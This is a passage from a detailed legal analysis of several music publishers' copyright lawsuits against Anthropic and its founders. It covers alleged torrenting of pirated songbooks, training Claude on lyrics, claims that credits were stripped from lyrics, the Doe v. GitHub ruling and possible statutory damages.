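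The publishers' best precedent, Judge Alsup's ruling on pirated library copies, therefore supports the smaller claim. Nearly all the money at stake depends on the claim over training, and Alsup held that training on books was fair use.

A song on both lists would bring only one award. Suing the founders doesn't increase the total either, because defendants who are jointly liable for an infringement owe one award between them. Anthropic could try to reduce the $107.1 million by arguing that each songbook is a single work, but the publishers would answer that they own, register and license the songs separately.

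### What Anthropic allegedly downloaded

Much of this account comes from the authors' case, in which Alsup found that Anthropic had taken millions of books from Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror. The publishers add details from Mann's sworn testimony in August 2025 and from other filings in that case.

At least two US federal courts had already ruled against LibGen, and the US Trade Representative had included it in an annual review of piracy markets since at least 2016. The Pirate Library Mirror copied the contents of Z-Library, another pirate site, which had begun as a copy of LibGen. The Mirror's operators announced, "We deliberately violate the copyright law in most countries."

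In 2022, before using the Pirate Library Mirror, Anthropic's engineers compared the mirror's seven million books with the five million Mann had already taken from LibGen, then took only the two million they were missing. One founder told colleagues about the new source, writing "just in time!", and an employee replied, "zlibrary my beloved". The comparison is useful evidence of willfulness because it suggests Anthropic chose these files deliberately.

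Anthropic also downloaded a catalogue of each library, with details such as titles, authors and ISBNs. The publishers searched the catalogues for their songs and say they found many hundreds of books of lyrics and sheet music, including *The Best Songs Ever*, an Elton John greatest-hits songbook and a guitar edition of the Rolling Stones' *Let It Bleed*. Many came from Hal Leonard and Alfred Music, which print songbooks under licence from the publishers.

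A catalogue entry shows that a library offered a book, but not that Anthropic received a readable copy. The stored files would be better evidence, and the publishers should be able to check them, since the authors' settlement does not require Anthropic to destroy files it must keep as evidence.

The publishers also allege that Anthropic likely torrented films and music. They infer this from its use of BitTorrent and the popularity of such files there, which is weak evidence.

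### Uploading while downloading

BitTorrent divides a file, such as a songbook, into pieces. Once a downloader's computer has one piece, it can send that piece to a stranger while fetching another from someone else. Popular files download quickly because everyone downloading them can also supply them.

Downloading the songbook reproduces the songs in it, while uploading distributes them to the public. The Copyright Act gives the owner a separate right over each act, and the publishers claim that Anthropic violated both rights. Proving both violations would not increase the statutory award for a song, but the upload claim could still matter because uploading is harder to excuse. A company that says it copied a book to study the language in it would still have to explain why it gave pieces of the book to strangers.

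Neither of the 2025 book rulings decided whether such uploads infringe, and the publishers still have to prove that any took place. They estimate that other users shared each work thousands or tens of thousands of times, but this is a guess based on how BitTorrent usually works. The true number depends on Anthropic's software settings and on how many other people wanted the same files at the time, and few may have been looking for an easy-guitar book while Anthropic was downloading it.

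### Can fair use excuse the torrenting?

The publishers call the torrenting a "standalone act" of infringement. They argue that Anthropic infringed as soon as it downloaded each book, and that later training on some of the books could not undo that. Like Alsup, they stress that Anthropic put the files in a general library it meant to keep forever, including books it never selected for training.

The publishers also cite Anthropic's denial that it trained any commercial Claude model on these books, which makes the downloads harder to defend as a step towards training. Anthropic could answer that it used some of the books in research models.

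Another argument is that Anthropic could have bought the songbooks, which Hal Leonard and Alfred were selling. According to the publishers, Amodei acknowledged at the time that there were many places to buy books but wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". Alsup counted lost sales of this kind against Anthropic.

Anthropic's best precedent is Judge Chhabria's ruling for Meta, in which he judged the downloading by its eventual purpose. Anthropic contests the torrenting claim but has not asked Lee to dismiss it at this early stage. That is sensible, because its defence depends on evidence of why it took the files and what it did with them.

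Anthropic may also argue that the claim is too late. Copyright owners have three years to sue, and both rounds of torrenting were more than three years old by January 2026. In California's federal courts, however, the period generally starts when the owner discovers the infringement or reasonably should have. The publishers say they learned of the torrenting in July 2025, and they accuse Anthropic of concealing it during discovery in the first case. Anthropic argued in that case that the publishers could have known in August 2024. That argument helped Anthropic keep torrenting out of the first case, but it would not make the second suit late, because August 2024 was seventeen months before the suit.

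### The claims about newer Claude models

The longer list concerns models that Anthropic released after the publishers amended their first complaint in April 2025. In January 2026, those models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In April 2026, Concord Music Group's *First Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) added Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but did not change the numbers of songs.

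Because the publishers allege that Anthropic trains each model from scratch, they can treat every release as a new infringement rather than a continuation of the copying in the first case.

The publishers have little direct evidence of what these models were trained on. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described the training data only in general terms, as a mixture that included public web pages up to July 2025, data from other companies and material from users who had agreed to share it. The publishers infer that the web pages included lyrics from licensed sites such as Musixmatch, LyricFind and Genius. This is very likely for well-known songs, especially as Anthropic says in the first case that it needed essentially all public web text. Their allegation that Anthropic still trains on The Pile has less support, because the Anthropic research paper they cite dates from 2021.

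The claim about Claude's answers is weaker still. The publishers say that Anthropic's guardrails cover the lyrics of only a limited number of songs, including the 500 in the first case. If so, it should have been fairly easy to get Claude to print the lyrics of one of the roughly 20,000 others, but the publishers quoted no such answer.

Instead they cited research on jailbreaking, or wording a prompt to get around a model's safeguards. They also quoted an internal Anthropic report ("Large LMs memorize A LOT, like a LOT") and described employees asking Claude for lyrics in early 2023, including those of Bob Dylan's "Desolation Row". This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic knew its early models could memorise songs, but it doesn't show what the models of 2025 and 2026 output.

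### The case against Amodei and Mann

People who infringe copyright for their employer can be personally liable. The claim against Mann is straightforward because he downloaded the LibGen files himself.

The publishers accuse Amodei of approving and directing it. They say Mann discussed LibGen with him and other senior staff before downloading anything. Amodei had called the site "sketchy", and Anthropic's own archive team had judged it a "blatant violation of copyright". The publishers allege that he and others approved the download anyway, and that the leadership made a similar decision about the Pirate Library Mirror in 2022. They add that Amodei and Mann had already worked on torrenting books at OpenAI before they founded Anthropic. If true, this would make it harder for either man to say that he did not understand what LibGen was.

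At first the publishers accused both founders, Amodei and Mann, only of direct infringement. Their contributory claim was against Anthropic, over lyrics that Claude's users obtained. Twelve days after the Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability in *Cox*, the publishers dropped that claim and brought a new contributory claim against the founders over the torrenting. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026) suggested the publishers wanted to focus on the founders' intent, using testimony and other evidence newly unsealed in the authors' case.

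The change makes sense because it is hard to show that Anthropic wanted users to extract lyrics from Claude, particularly when it had built guardrails to prevent it. A message approving a download from a pirate library would be much stronger evidence of intent.

On 3 August, Amodei asked Lee to dismiss the direct claim against him. His lawyers argued that the complaint "asserts zero facts of any unlawful copying by Dr. Amodei himself", and that the allegations describe contributory infringement at most. He did not ask her to dismiss the contributory claim, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026). The publishers replied on 31 August that a chief executive infringes directly when he authorises or directs the copying.

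The two sides disagree about what counts as copying. If a manager tells an assistant to photocopy a songbook, the assistant operates the machine, but the copy exists because of the manager's order. In *Committee for Idaho's High Desert v. Yost* (1996), a dispute over the use of an environmental group's name, the federal appeals court for California held that company officers are generally liable for wrongs they authorise or direct, which supports the publishers' position. Amodei's position fits the rule that a direct infringer must have caused the copying through his own conduct.

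The publishers can prove direct infringement without showing that Amodei knew the copying was unlawful, but to prove contributory infringement they must now show that he induced it or provided a service tailored to it. If he did tell Mann to torrent the books, they may well be able to prove inducement, so he could remain in the case even if the direct claim fails. He called LibGen "sketchy," which shows that he had doubts about it. The archive team's harsher judgment would be stronger evidence if he saw it before he gave his approval.

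Naming Amodei and Mann as defendants makes their own decisions an issue in the case, and the publishers want any injunction to bind both men as well as the company. The publishers do not need the founders' money, since Anthropic could easily pay $107.1 million. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell also named the two founders when they sued in August, Fortune (2026) reported.

### What Lee dismissed on 4 November

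By August 2026 the publishers were on their third version of the complaint. They had voluntarily withdrawn the claim that Anthropic was vicariously liable for its users' infringement, according to AI Musicpreneur. The withdrawal was without prejudice, so they can bring the claim again.

Anthropic filed its own motion the same day as Amodei. It asked Lee to dismiss only the claim about lyrics in Claude's answers and the claim about removed copyright management information. The publishers called Anthropic's arguments "thin challenges", according to Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*.

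Lee was due to hear both motions on 4 November. Law360 reported that she dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei that day and gave the publishers leave to amend. Its short summary describes the dismissed claims as covering lyrics from more than 20,000 songs, which could suggest that the whole case had ended.

That is very unlikely. Neither motion attacked the whole complaint, and judges seldom dismiss claims that no defendant has challenged. Law360 also names Anthropic and Amodei but not Mann, which matches the two motions. If Lee granted both in full and went no further, the claims now stand as follows:

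| Claim | Against | Position after 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement by torrenting | Anthropic and Mann | Continues |
| Direct infringement by torrenting | Amodei | Dismissed, with leave to amend |
| Contributory infringement by torrenting | Amodei and Mann | Continues |
| Infringement in training newer models | Anthropic | Continues |
| Infringement in Claude's answers | Anthropic | Dismissed, with leave to amend |
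| Removal of copyright management information | Anthropic | Probably dismissed, with leave to amend |

The last entry is the least certain, because Law360's summary refers only to infringement.

Law360 does not report Lee's reasons, but the motions suggest them. Anthropic's main objection to the output claim was that the publishers had listed about 21,000 songs without giving "even a single example" of an infringing answer. Their 2023 complaint had included ten examples, and the lack of any in this one probably decided the ruling on that claim. Amodei similarly objected that the publishers had described other people's copying but none of his own.

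Anthropic challenged the claim about copyright management information by arguing that the law forbids removing such details only from a complete work. Here, it said, that meant a song's words and music together, and the publishers had not accused it of having both. Lee had let a similar claim go ahead in the first case in October 2025, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2025) reported. But in September 2026 the federal appeals court for California upheld the dismissal of such claims against an AI coding model in *Doe v. GitHub*. A day later, Anthropic cited the decision to Lee in the first case, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The decision may have led her to take a stricter view in the second case.

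Anthropic had wanted the output claim dismissed for good, arguing that the publishers had already spent years looking for an example, but leave to amend gives them another chance. They could ask a recent Claude model for songs on the longer list and attach any lyrics it prints, as they did in 2023. Failure to get any would support Anthropic's argument that its guardrails work. To revive the direct claim against Amodei, the publishers would need more detail about what he ordered, and Lee would have to accept that giving the order is enough. No amended complaint had been reported by early December 2026.

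The dismissal does not by itself reduce the $3 billion maximum, because the training claim covers the same 20,517 songs as the output claim. But Lee is still considering in the first case whether training on lyrics is fair use. If she decides that it is, the training claim in the second case will probably fail too. The publishers would then be left with the 714 torrented songs and a maximum of $107.1 million, unless they had revived the output claim.

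## BMG's suit and the claim that song credits were stripped out

The music publisher BMG sued Anthropic on 17 March 2026, about seven weeks after Concord, Universal and ABKCO filed their second suit. BMG alleges much the same copying and describes in detail how Anthropic allegedly stripped titles, songwriters' names and copyright notices from lyrics before training Claude on them. Most of the other publishers suing Anthropic also make this stripping claim, but an appeals court ruling in September 2026 has made it harder to win.

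BMG describes itself as the fourth-largest music company in the world, with rights in nearly four million compositions. Its suit covers 493 of them, according to Axios. Claims Journal (2026) reported that these include songs by the Rolling Stones, Bruno Mars and Ariana Grande. BMG says it wrote to Anthropic on 24 December 2025 to demand that the company stop, and received no reply. The letter could help prove that any later infringement was willful.

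### The copying BMG alleges

In March, BMG made five claims: infringement in training and in Claude's answers, infringement by torrenting, contributory liability for users' infringement, vicarious liability for that infringement, and removal of copyright management information. Unlike the publishers in the second Concord case, BMG did not sue Anthropic's founders.

BMG alleges in its complaint that "You Can't Always Get What You Want" appears in a Rolling Stones sheet music anthology in Books3, and that "7 Rings" and "Rain on Me" appear in the YouTube captions in The Pile. Anyone with a copy of these datasets can check the examples, which makes them better evidence than a general statement that Anthropic scraped lyrics sites. BMG still has to prove that Anthropic trained Claude on those files.

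BMG also objects to songbooks that Anthropic may have bought and scanned. It argues that Google scanned books to help the public find them, while Anthropic did it for profit. This argument does not address Judge Alsup's reason for approving the scans, which was that Anthropic had bought the books.

The maximum for infringement is $150,000 for each of the 493 songs, or about $74 million. BMG asks for up to $150,000 per song "as part of each distinct infringing activity", which would mean separate awards for training on a song and torrenting it. That request will probably fail because damages are limited to one award per work. On the credit-removal claim, one proven violation for each song could add as much as $12.3 million.

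### The amended complaint and Anthropic's motion

In its original complaint, BMG alleged that Claude had given users the lyrics of songs such as "Uptown Funk" and "Kryptonite", but it quoted none of the answers. The amended complaint has six examples, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026). BMG also seems to have dropped two claims, since credit removal was its fifth claim in March and is now its third. They were probably contributory and vicarious liability, because the Supreme Court decided *Cox* eight days after BMG sued, and the publishers in the first Concord case dropped those claims in April.

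On 13 October 2026 Anthropic asked Judge Lee to dismiss from the amended complaint the whole credit-removal claim and the claim about answers from models released after the first Concord case began in October 2023. On the claim about answers, Anthropic argues that all six examples come from a 2023 declaration by the investigator in that case, and that BMG itself says later models have stronger guardrails. Lee will hear the motion on 24 February 2027.

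BMG has a slightly stronger output claim than the publishers in the second Concord case, who had no examples when Lee dismissed theirs on 4 November. But the investigator was presumably testing songs on the Concord publishers' list, some of which BMG may partly own. BMG alleges that the newer guardrails protect only the songs on that list. If so, its six examples involve the songs that Claude is now least likely to print. A recent answer containing a BMG song not on the list would be much stronger evidence.

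Anthropic's motion does not challenge the claims about training, torrenting or the answers of the oldest models. Even if Anthropic wins it, the $74 million maximum could remain, because BMG needs to prove only one kind of infringement for each song.

### How a web page becomes training text

Suppose a licensed site displays the lyrics of "Uptown Funk". The page also contains a menu, adverts, links to other songs, the writers' names and a copyright notice. A developer who wants only the main text runs the page through an extraction program.

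Such a program typically divides the page into blocks and estimates which ones hold the main text. It treats a long block with few links as likely content and a short block full of links as a likely menu. It saves the selected blocks as plain text and leaves out the rest. A copyright notice is usually a short line at the bottom of the page, often among links, so the program can drop it without having any rule about copyright.

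| Part of the page | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Menu, adverts and links | Left out |
| Title and performer | Kept, left out or saved separately, depending on the program |
| Lyrics | Kept, though short lines can confuse the program |
| Songwriters' names | Often left out |
| Copyright notice in the footer | Usually left out |

BMG alleges that Anthropic tested at least three of these programs. Readability is the basis of the reading mode in some web browsers, Newspaper collects news articles, and jusText compiles text for language research. According to BMG, which cites a filing from the first Concord case, Anthropic found that jusText left in too much "useless junk" or "boilerplate". Newspaper was better at removing footers and footnotes, including owners' names and copyright notices. BMG says that Anthropic chose Newspaper for this reason and still uses it.

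An innocent explanation is that Anthropic wanted cleaner text. A footer that appears on a million pages teaches a model very little, uses up computing time and may turn up in answers where it makes no sense. Programmers also use "boilerplate" for menus and cookie warnings. The choice of Newspaper would be damaging if Anthropic compared the programs by how many copyright notices they removed. But if it compared them by how clean the text was overall, it may have known that the credits would be lost without particularly wanting that.

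BMG also alleges that Anthropic removed any remaining credits when it converted the text into tokens. This is unlikely, because that step changes the form of the text but keeps the words, so it would normally keep any copyright notice that the extraction program had left in.

### What Anthropic must have known

Section 1202, which the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) quotes, covers both removing credits and distributing works whose credits have been removed. Either way, a plaintiff has to show two things about the defendant's state of mind, a requirement lawyers call "double scienter". First, the defendant must have removed the credits intentionally, or distributed the work knowing that they had been removed without the owner's permission. Second, the defendant must have known, or had reasonable grounds to know, that this would help or hide an infringement.

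The evidence about Newspaper mainly concerns the first requirement. On the second, BMG argues that missing credits conceal Anthropic's copying and keep users from learning who owns a lyric. BMG also cites Anthropic's promise to defend business customers against copyright claims. That promise shows that Anthropic expected lawsuits, but not that it expected missing credits to cause or hide infringement.

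A decision that binds Lee makes the second requirement difficult to meet. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers sued a software company whose programs stripped identifying data from their pictures of houses. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for the company. It held that the photographers had to show the company had reason to think infringement was a likely result, not just a general possibility. In *5th Circuit puts its own spin on the server test* (2026), the law professor Rebecca Tushnet similarly doubts that section 1202 should apply to a company that removes web addresses as a general practice, even if some of them count as copyright information.

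Lee dismissed this claim in the first Concord case in March 2025, with leave to amend, but allowed an amended version in October. According to Loeb & Loeb, the publishers had added the allegation that Anthropic deliberately chose Newspaper so that Claude would not print credits with copyrighted material. The publishers need evidence of this to survive Anthropic's pending motion for summary judgment.

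The claim may also depend on fair use. Two days after ruling that Meta's training was fair use, Judge Chhabria also gave Meta summary judgment on the authors' credit-removal claim, in an order that Authors Alliance (2025) cited in a court brief. He reasoned that removing the credits could not have concealed an infringement if the training did not infringe. If Lee holds that training on lyrics is fair use, music publishers will probably have to connect the missing credits to some other infringement, such as in Claude's answers.

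### The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Doe v. GitHub*

The Ninth Circuit decided *Doe v. GitHub* on 16 September 2026. The plaintiffs were anonymous programmers who had published code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Many licences on the site let others reuse code if they keep the author's name and copyright notice with it. GitHub and OpenAI developed Copilot, an AI tool that writes code, and trained it on billions of lines of public code. The programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without the required notices.

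The trial judge, Jon Tigar, had dismissed the claim because the programmers had not plausibly alleged identical copies, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024). The appeals court upheld the dismissal. Judge Eric Miller wrote in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) that Copilot does not remove information from a copy of an existing work but creates "new works that never contained that information".

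The reasoning depends on the words "remove or alter". Tearing the title page out of a poetry book removes the poet's name. Someone who writes out one of the poems from memory and leaves off the name may have infringed the copyright in the poem, but they haven't removed the name from anything.

Before the ruling, Bersh (2026) proposed in a *Stanford Law Review* note allowing these claims only when an AI system's output exactly matches its training data. The Ninth Circuit's test can be stricter. The programmers offered examples of "essentially verbatim" copies but lost because they had not alleged facts showing removal. A close match can still be circumstantial evidence of removal, according to *Doe v. Github* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported GitHub's side.

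In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Joe Mullin (2026) welcomed the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had also filed a brief. He described the lawsuit as an attempt to turn a narrow rule into a new source of liability.

The Fifth Circuit (2026) had ruled on the same question in August, in a dispute over an architecture firm's designs for two developments near Austin. Both courts now require removal from an existing copy, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

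The GitHub programmers also argued that the defendants had removed their notices while preparing the training data. The Ninth Circuit refused to consider this argument because, as Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reported, the programmers had not given the court enough notice of it. The ruling therefore does not decide whether stripping credits before training breaks the law.

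### Is stripping credits during training different?

The ruling seriously weakens any claim that Claude removes credits when it prints a lyric, because Claude generates the words one token at a time and does not edit a stored lyrics page. BMG argues that Claude omits the credits because Anthropic removed them earlier. But Claude may also omit them because a user who asks for the words of "Uptown Funk" has not asked who wrote it, or because it learned the writers' names from a different page than the lyrics.

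Extraction looks much more like removal than a trained model's answer does, because the program starts with a page that contains both a lyric and its credits and directly produces a file with only the lyric. Anthropic could argue that this file is also a new copy that never contained the credits, since the original page may remain unchanged. But editing a digital file often means saving a new version, so this argument would let a company avoid the statute by keeping the original.

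Publishers would still have to show where each lyric came from, because Anthropic did not necessarily remove the credits itself.

| Source of the lyric | Who could have removed the credits |
|---|---|
| A page Anthropic scraped | Anthropic, if its extraction program left them out |
| Common Crawl | Anthropic if it took the full page; Common Crawl if it took the ready-made text version |
| Web pages in The Pile | EleutherAI, which ran them through jusText before releasing the dataset |
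| YouTube captions in The Pile | Possibly nobody, since captions often contain only the words sung |
| A torrented songbook | Anthropic, if it later extracted the text without the credits |

To cover datasets that other people prepared, BMG alleges that Anthropic distributed works knowing that someone had removed their credits. Training a model in private is hard to describe as distribution. Uploading a songbook through BitTorrent is easier to describe that way, but the claim fails if the book still had its credits.

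The best evidence would be a saved lyrics page with its credits, the text that Anthropic's program produced from it, and records of why Anthropic chose that program. Anthropic argues that BMG has not plausibly alleged that credits were removed from its songs during training, or that Anthropic had the required knowledge. Lee accepted similar allegations about Newspaper in October 2025, which helps BMG. However, the appeals court had not decided *GitHub* by then, and Lee may have taken a stricter view in her 4 November order.

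Courts have also disagreed about how much a plaintiff must allege. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York let claims of intentional credit removal proceed against OpenAI, as Sookman (2025) reported. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reported that a judge in California dismissed an artist's claim that Meta had removed credits from art used in training, but allowed the artist to try again.

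Lee's decision will matter to the publishers who sued later. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell seek up to $25,000 for each removal, Fortune reported, and the Elvis owners want up to $6.85 million on this claim. Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog* describes the same allegation by a music holdings company, apparently Reservoir. The largest potential sum is in the second Concord case, where the maximum would be about $513 million if the publishers revived the claim and proved one violation for each of their 20,517 songs.

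## The August 2026 suit by Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell

On 28 August 2026, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic, Dario Amodei and Ben Mann over "tens of thousands" of compositions. Axios reported that they filed late that Friday night, which is probably why some accounts give the date as the 29th. Universal's publishing companies had been in litigation with Anthropic since 2023, so the publishing arms of all three major music groups were now suing the company, as Music Business Worldwide's *Now Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic* (2026) noted.

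The plaintiffs are 35 companies, some with catalogues that go back decades. They include Jobete, the publisher of many Motown hits, and the company that the singing cowboy Gene Autry set up for his songs. The songs named in the complaint include "Ain't No Mountain High Enough", "Here Comes Santa Claus" and Taylor Swift's "Paper Rings".

Like the second Concord case, this suit has two lists of songs. Exhibit A lists hundreds of songs in books that Anthropic allegedly torrented, and the publishers seek to hold the two founders personally liable for those. Exhibit B lists the tens of thousands of songs that the publishers say Anthropic used to train Claude. They also claim that Anthropic removed copyright management information.

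### How Anthropic allegedly obtained the lyrics

The publishers describe five sources of lyrics. Only the first two are plainly piracy.

| Source | Evidence the publishers cite | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Books torrented from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror | Judge Alsup's findings, and catalogue entries such as *Best of Taylor Swift Songbook* | Alsup held that keeping pirated books in a library was not fair use |
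| Books3 | Alsup's finding that Mann downloaded 196,640 pirated books, and an internal memo on their "legal status" | The same |
| Common Crawl and The Pile | Anthropic's past use of both, and published research on their contents | Undecided for lyrics |
| Websites that Anthropic scraped itself | Anthropic's statement that it runs a web crawler | Undecided for lyrics |
| Second-hand books that Anthropic scanned and destroyed | Alsup's findings, and a 2024 planning document | Alsup held that the scanning was fair use |

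The publishers quote Mann telling colleagues that LibGen was "sketchy AF", slang for extremely dubious. In the January suit, the other publishers had attributed the word "sketchy" to Amodei. Mann later testified that he had discussed with Anthropic's lawyers whether the download was legal, but he would not say whether it was "exactly lawful or not". These statements help the publishers argue that any infringement was willful.

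### Scraping Musixmatch and LyricFind

Musixmatch and LyricFind pay music publishers for the right to display lyrics. The publishers allege that Anthropic copied their songs from both companies' websites with its own crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves them. They say it also obtained pages from the same sites through Common Crawl.

The publishers have little direct evidence of the crawling. In documents it published with Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it collects training data from public websites with a crawler called ClaudeBot, but that does not show which sites ClaudeBot visited. Still, according to PayAuthors, Anthropic argues in the first Concord case that it needed essentially all public web text, and it would be surprising if a collection on that scale had missed two of the main lyrics sites.

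The publishers cite a 2023 *Washington Post* analysis of websites in AI training data as evidence about Common Crawl. The newspaper examined C4, Google's filtered version of a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. Its findings make it likely that Common Crawl contained lyrics pages, but they don't show which pages Anthropic kept.

The lyrics sites' server logs may hold better evidence. A crawler's requests normally include its name, so Musixmatch and LyricFind could search their logs for ClaudeBot and count the lyrics it requested. Both companies do business with the publishers and have their own reasons to object to scraping.

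The publishers say that the scraping violated the sites' terms and conditions but do not quote any. Hong (2026) reported in *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* that Musixmatch's user agreement forbids scraping and that LyricFind's privacy policy restricts reproduction. A breach of those terms is mainly a matter between the site and its visitor and would not by itself make Anthropic liable to a song's owner. If copying the lyric was fair use, the site's terms would not turn it into infringement. But the terms make it harder for Anthropic to argue that the owners agreed to the copying by letting the lyrics appear on an open page.

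A court could treat these copies differently from pirated ones. Alsup objected that each pirated book replaced one Anthropic could have bought. Musixmatch had permission to show the lyrics and shows them to readers for free, so Anthropic did not start from an illegal copy or avoid a price that ordinary readers pay. But the permission covered display, and the publishers say they never allowed the sites' visitors to copy lyrics in bulk and train commercial models on them.

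Unlike the Elvis owners, Sony and Warner Chappell do not claim under section 1201 that Anthropic bypassed logins or paywalls on such sites. They may have had no evidence of this or may have concluded that the pages were open to anyone.

### Why the licences matter to market harm

Anthropic says lyrics are free online. When it fought the injunction in the first Concord case, it argued that excluding lyrics from training would be complicated because they appear all over the internet, according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell answer that lyrics are free only to the reader, since lyrics sites sell advertising beside the words and typically pass part of the revenue to the publishers.

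Suppose a site earns $10 in advertising for every 1,000 views of a lyric and pays half of it to the publisher. If 1,000 people get the words from Claude instead, the publisher loses $5. This kind of loss counts under the fourth fair-use factor because Claude's answer would replace a use that someone already pays for. But the loss depends on Claude printing the lyric. If Anthropic copies the page but Claude never reproduces the lyric, readers have the same reasons to visit the site as before.

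The publishers have some evidence that people use Claude this way. Anthropic's analysis of user conversations found requests to "find, analyze, or modify song lyrics" and to translate songs. People also go to lyrics sites for lyrics and translations. In March 2025 Judge Lee found that these sites offered a different service from Claude, but the analysis suggests the two overlap more than she thought. The analysis does not show how many people made such requests or how often Claude supplied copyrighted lyrics.

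The licences also show that there was a legal way to get lyrics, and the publishers accuse Anthropic of scraping to avoid paying a fee for AI training. The loss of that fee is a weaker form of harm, because the judges in both 2025 book rulings refused to count lost training fees. The publishers say they have agreements with AI companies whose platforms compete with Anthropic's, but they do not name the companies or say whether any of the agreements cover training a text model.

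The publishers also argue that Claude harms them by writing new lyrics. Complete Music Update's *The Sony and Warner music publishers finally get round to suing Anthropic* (2026) linked this part of the complaint to Judge Chhabria's ruling on market dilution. Some of the evidence is thin. The publishers cite Anthropic's research on how people in different occupations use Claude, which includes lyricists and a request to "write narrative, dramatic, lyric, or other types of poetry", where "lyric" describes a kind of poem rather than the words of a song.

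The complaint lists "competitive market substitutes" among the acts it calls infringing. But a new lyric that copies nothing protected is not itself an infringement. A court can consider it only as evidence of harm when deciding whether the copying behind it was fair use.

### The scanned second-hand books

According to the publishers, Anthropic bought millions of second-hand books, scanned them and destroyed the paper copies, including hundreds of songbooks or sheet music collections. The publishers do not name any of these titles. They could search the pirate libraries' catalogues for the torrented books, but they had no similar public list of the books Anthropic scanned. Purchase records would identify the titles, and Anthropic would have to produce those records in discovery if the court found them relevant.

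The evidence includes a 2024 planning document that became public in the authors' case and contains the sentence "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Hong reported that Anthropic called the work Project Panama, and that the plan had drawn a public backlash shortly before the suit.

Anthropic could have wanted to keep the project secret without believing it was illegal, for example to hide its plans from competitors or to avoid headlines about destroying books. The publishers themselves say that employees recognised how the practice would look to people who think AI is destroying the arts.

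The publishers' claim over this source is the weakest of the five, because Alsup approved Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought. The law firm McKool Smith concluded that Anthropic would arguably have been free to train on the authors' books if it had bought them.

Like BMG, the publishers contrast the scanning with Google Books, but Alsup's reasoning did not depend on a public benefit. They could also argue that second-hand sales earn them nothing, but that is true of every used songbook, and the copyright owner was paid when the book was sold new. Their better hope is that another judge will disagree with Alsup, whose ruling was not about songbooks.

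### Damages without a final list

The publishers want up to $150,000 for each song and up to $25,000 for each removal of copyright management information. They do not give a total, and no firm total is possible yet because they call both lists "illustrative and non-exhaustive" and plan to ask the court for permission to add more songs.

"Tens of thousands" should mean at least 20,000, which would put the maximum damages for infringement at $3 billion, about the same as in the second Concord case. Each additional 10,000 songs would add $1.5 billion. Hong said the case covered "thousands if not tens of thousands" of works, but in the complaint that phrase is an estimate of how many times other BitTorrent users shared each pirated work.

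Shared ownership makes the total even harder to predict. The publishers own only part of some songs, including "Uptown Funk", which BMG is also suing over. The limit of one award per song applies within a single lawsuit, so a court may have to decide whether part-owners who sue separately can each collect a full award.

The publishers also cite Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors to argue for a large sum, saying that Anthropic treats it as "just the cost of doing business". Courts can consider deterrence when they set statutory damages, so this argument could affect the award for each song. Besides money, they want an injunction, the destruction of infringing copies and an account of the lyrics Anthropic has trained on.

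### Is it a recycled lawsuit?

Anthropic told Hong that it would defend itself "robustly". A spokesperson called the case "the third lawsuit from the same lawyers" and said that it reused claims other publishers were already pursuing. The case is the third from the law firm Oppenheim + Zebrak, which also represents the publishers in both Concord cases, though a second firm, Pryor Cashman, has joined it here.

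Much of the rest is fair too. The defendants are the same as in the January suit, and the account of the torrenting repeats many of the same facts and quotations. Complete Music Update found the allegations "pretty familiar". Even the evidence on song credits comes from the first Concord case, including a chat message in which Mann and another founder, Jared Kaplan, were unhappy that an extraction program had left an owner's name and a "© 2019" notice in a web page's footer. The message is stronger evidence that Anthropic wanted copyright notices removed than the "useless junk" remarks BMG quotes. But the publishers point out that Amodei had cleaned web pages with similar programs at OpenAI, which makes the practice look more like routine data preparation than an attempt to hide infringement.

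Some of the material is newer:

- In his formal answer to the second Concord complaint, Mann admitted that he had discussed acquiring LibGen's data with Amodei and that "Dr. Amodei approved". The publishers no longer have to infer the approval from company policy.
- The publishers name six songs, including "Redbone" and "California Gurls", whose words they say Claude gave to outside users. They take these examples from filings in the first Concord case.
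- They allege that Anthropic trained at least one commercial Claude model on synthetic data, meaning text written by another model, and that the other model had learned from pirated books.
- The list of models now runs to Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026.

The six songs could matter soon. On 4 November, Law360 reported, Lee dismissed claims in the second Concord case, where the publishers had quoted no infringing answer from Claude. Sony and Warner Chappell have at least a few such answers. BMG also has six examples, but Anthropic argues that they all come from an investigator's 2023 tests, according to PayAuthors. Answers to outside users would avoid the objection that the copyright owners had requested the copies themselves. Six songs are still very few among the tens of thousands listed, and Anthropic could ask the court to limit the claim to those songs or to the models that reproduced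 them.

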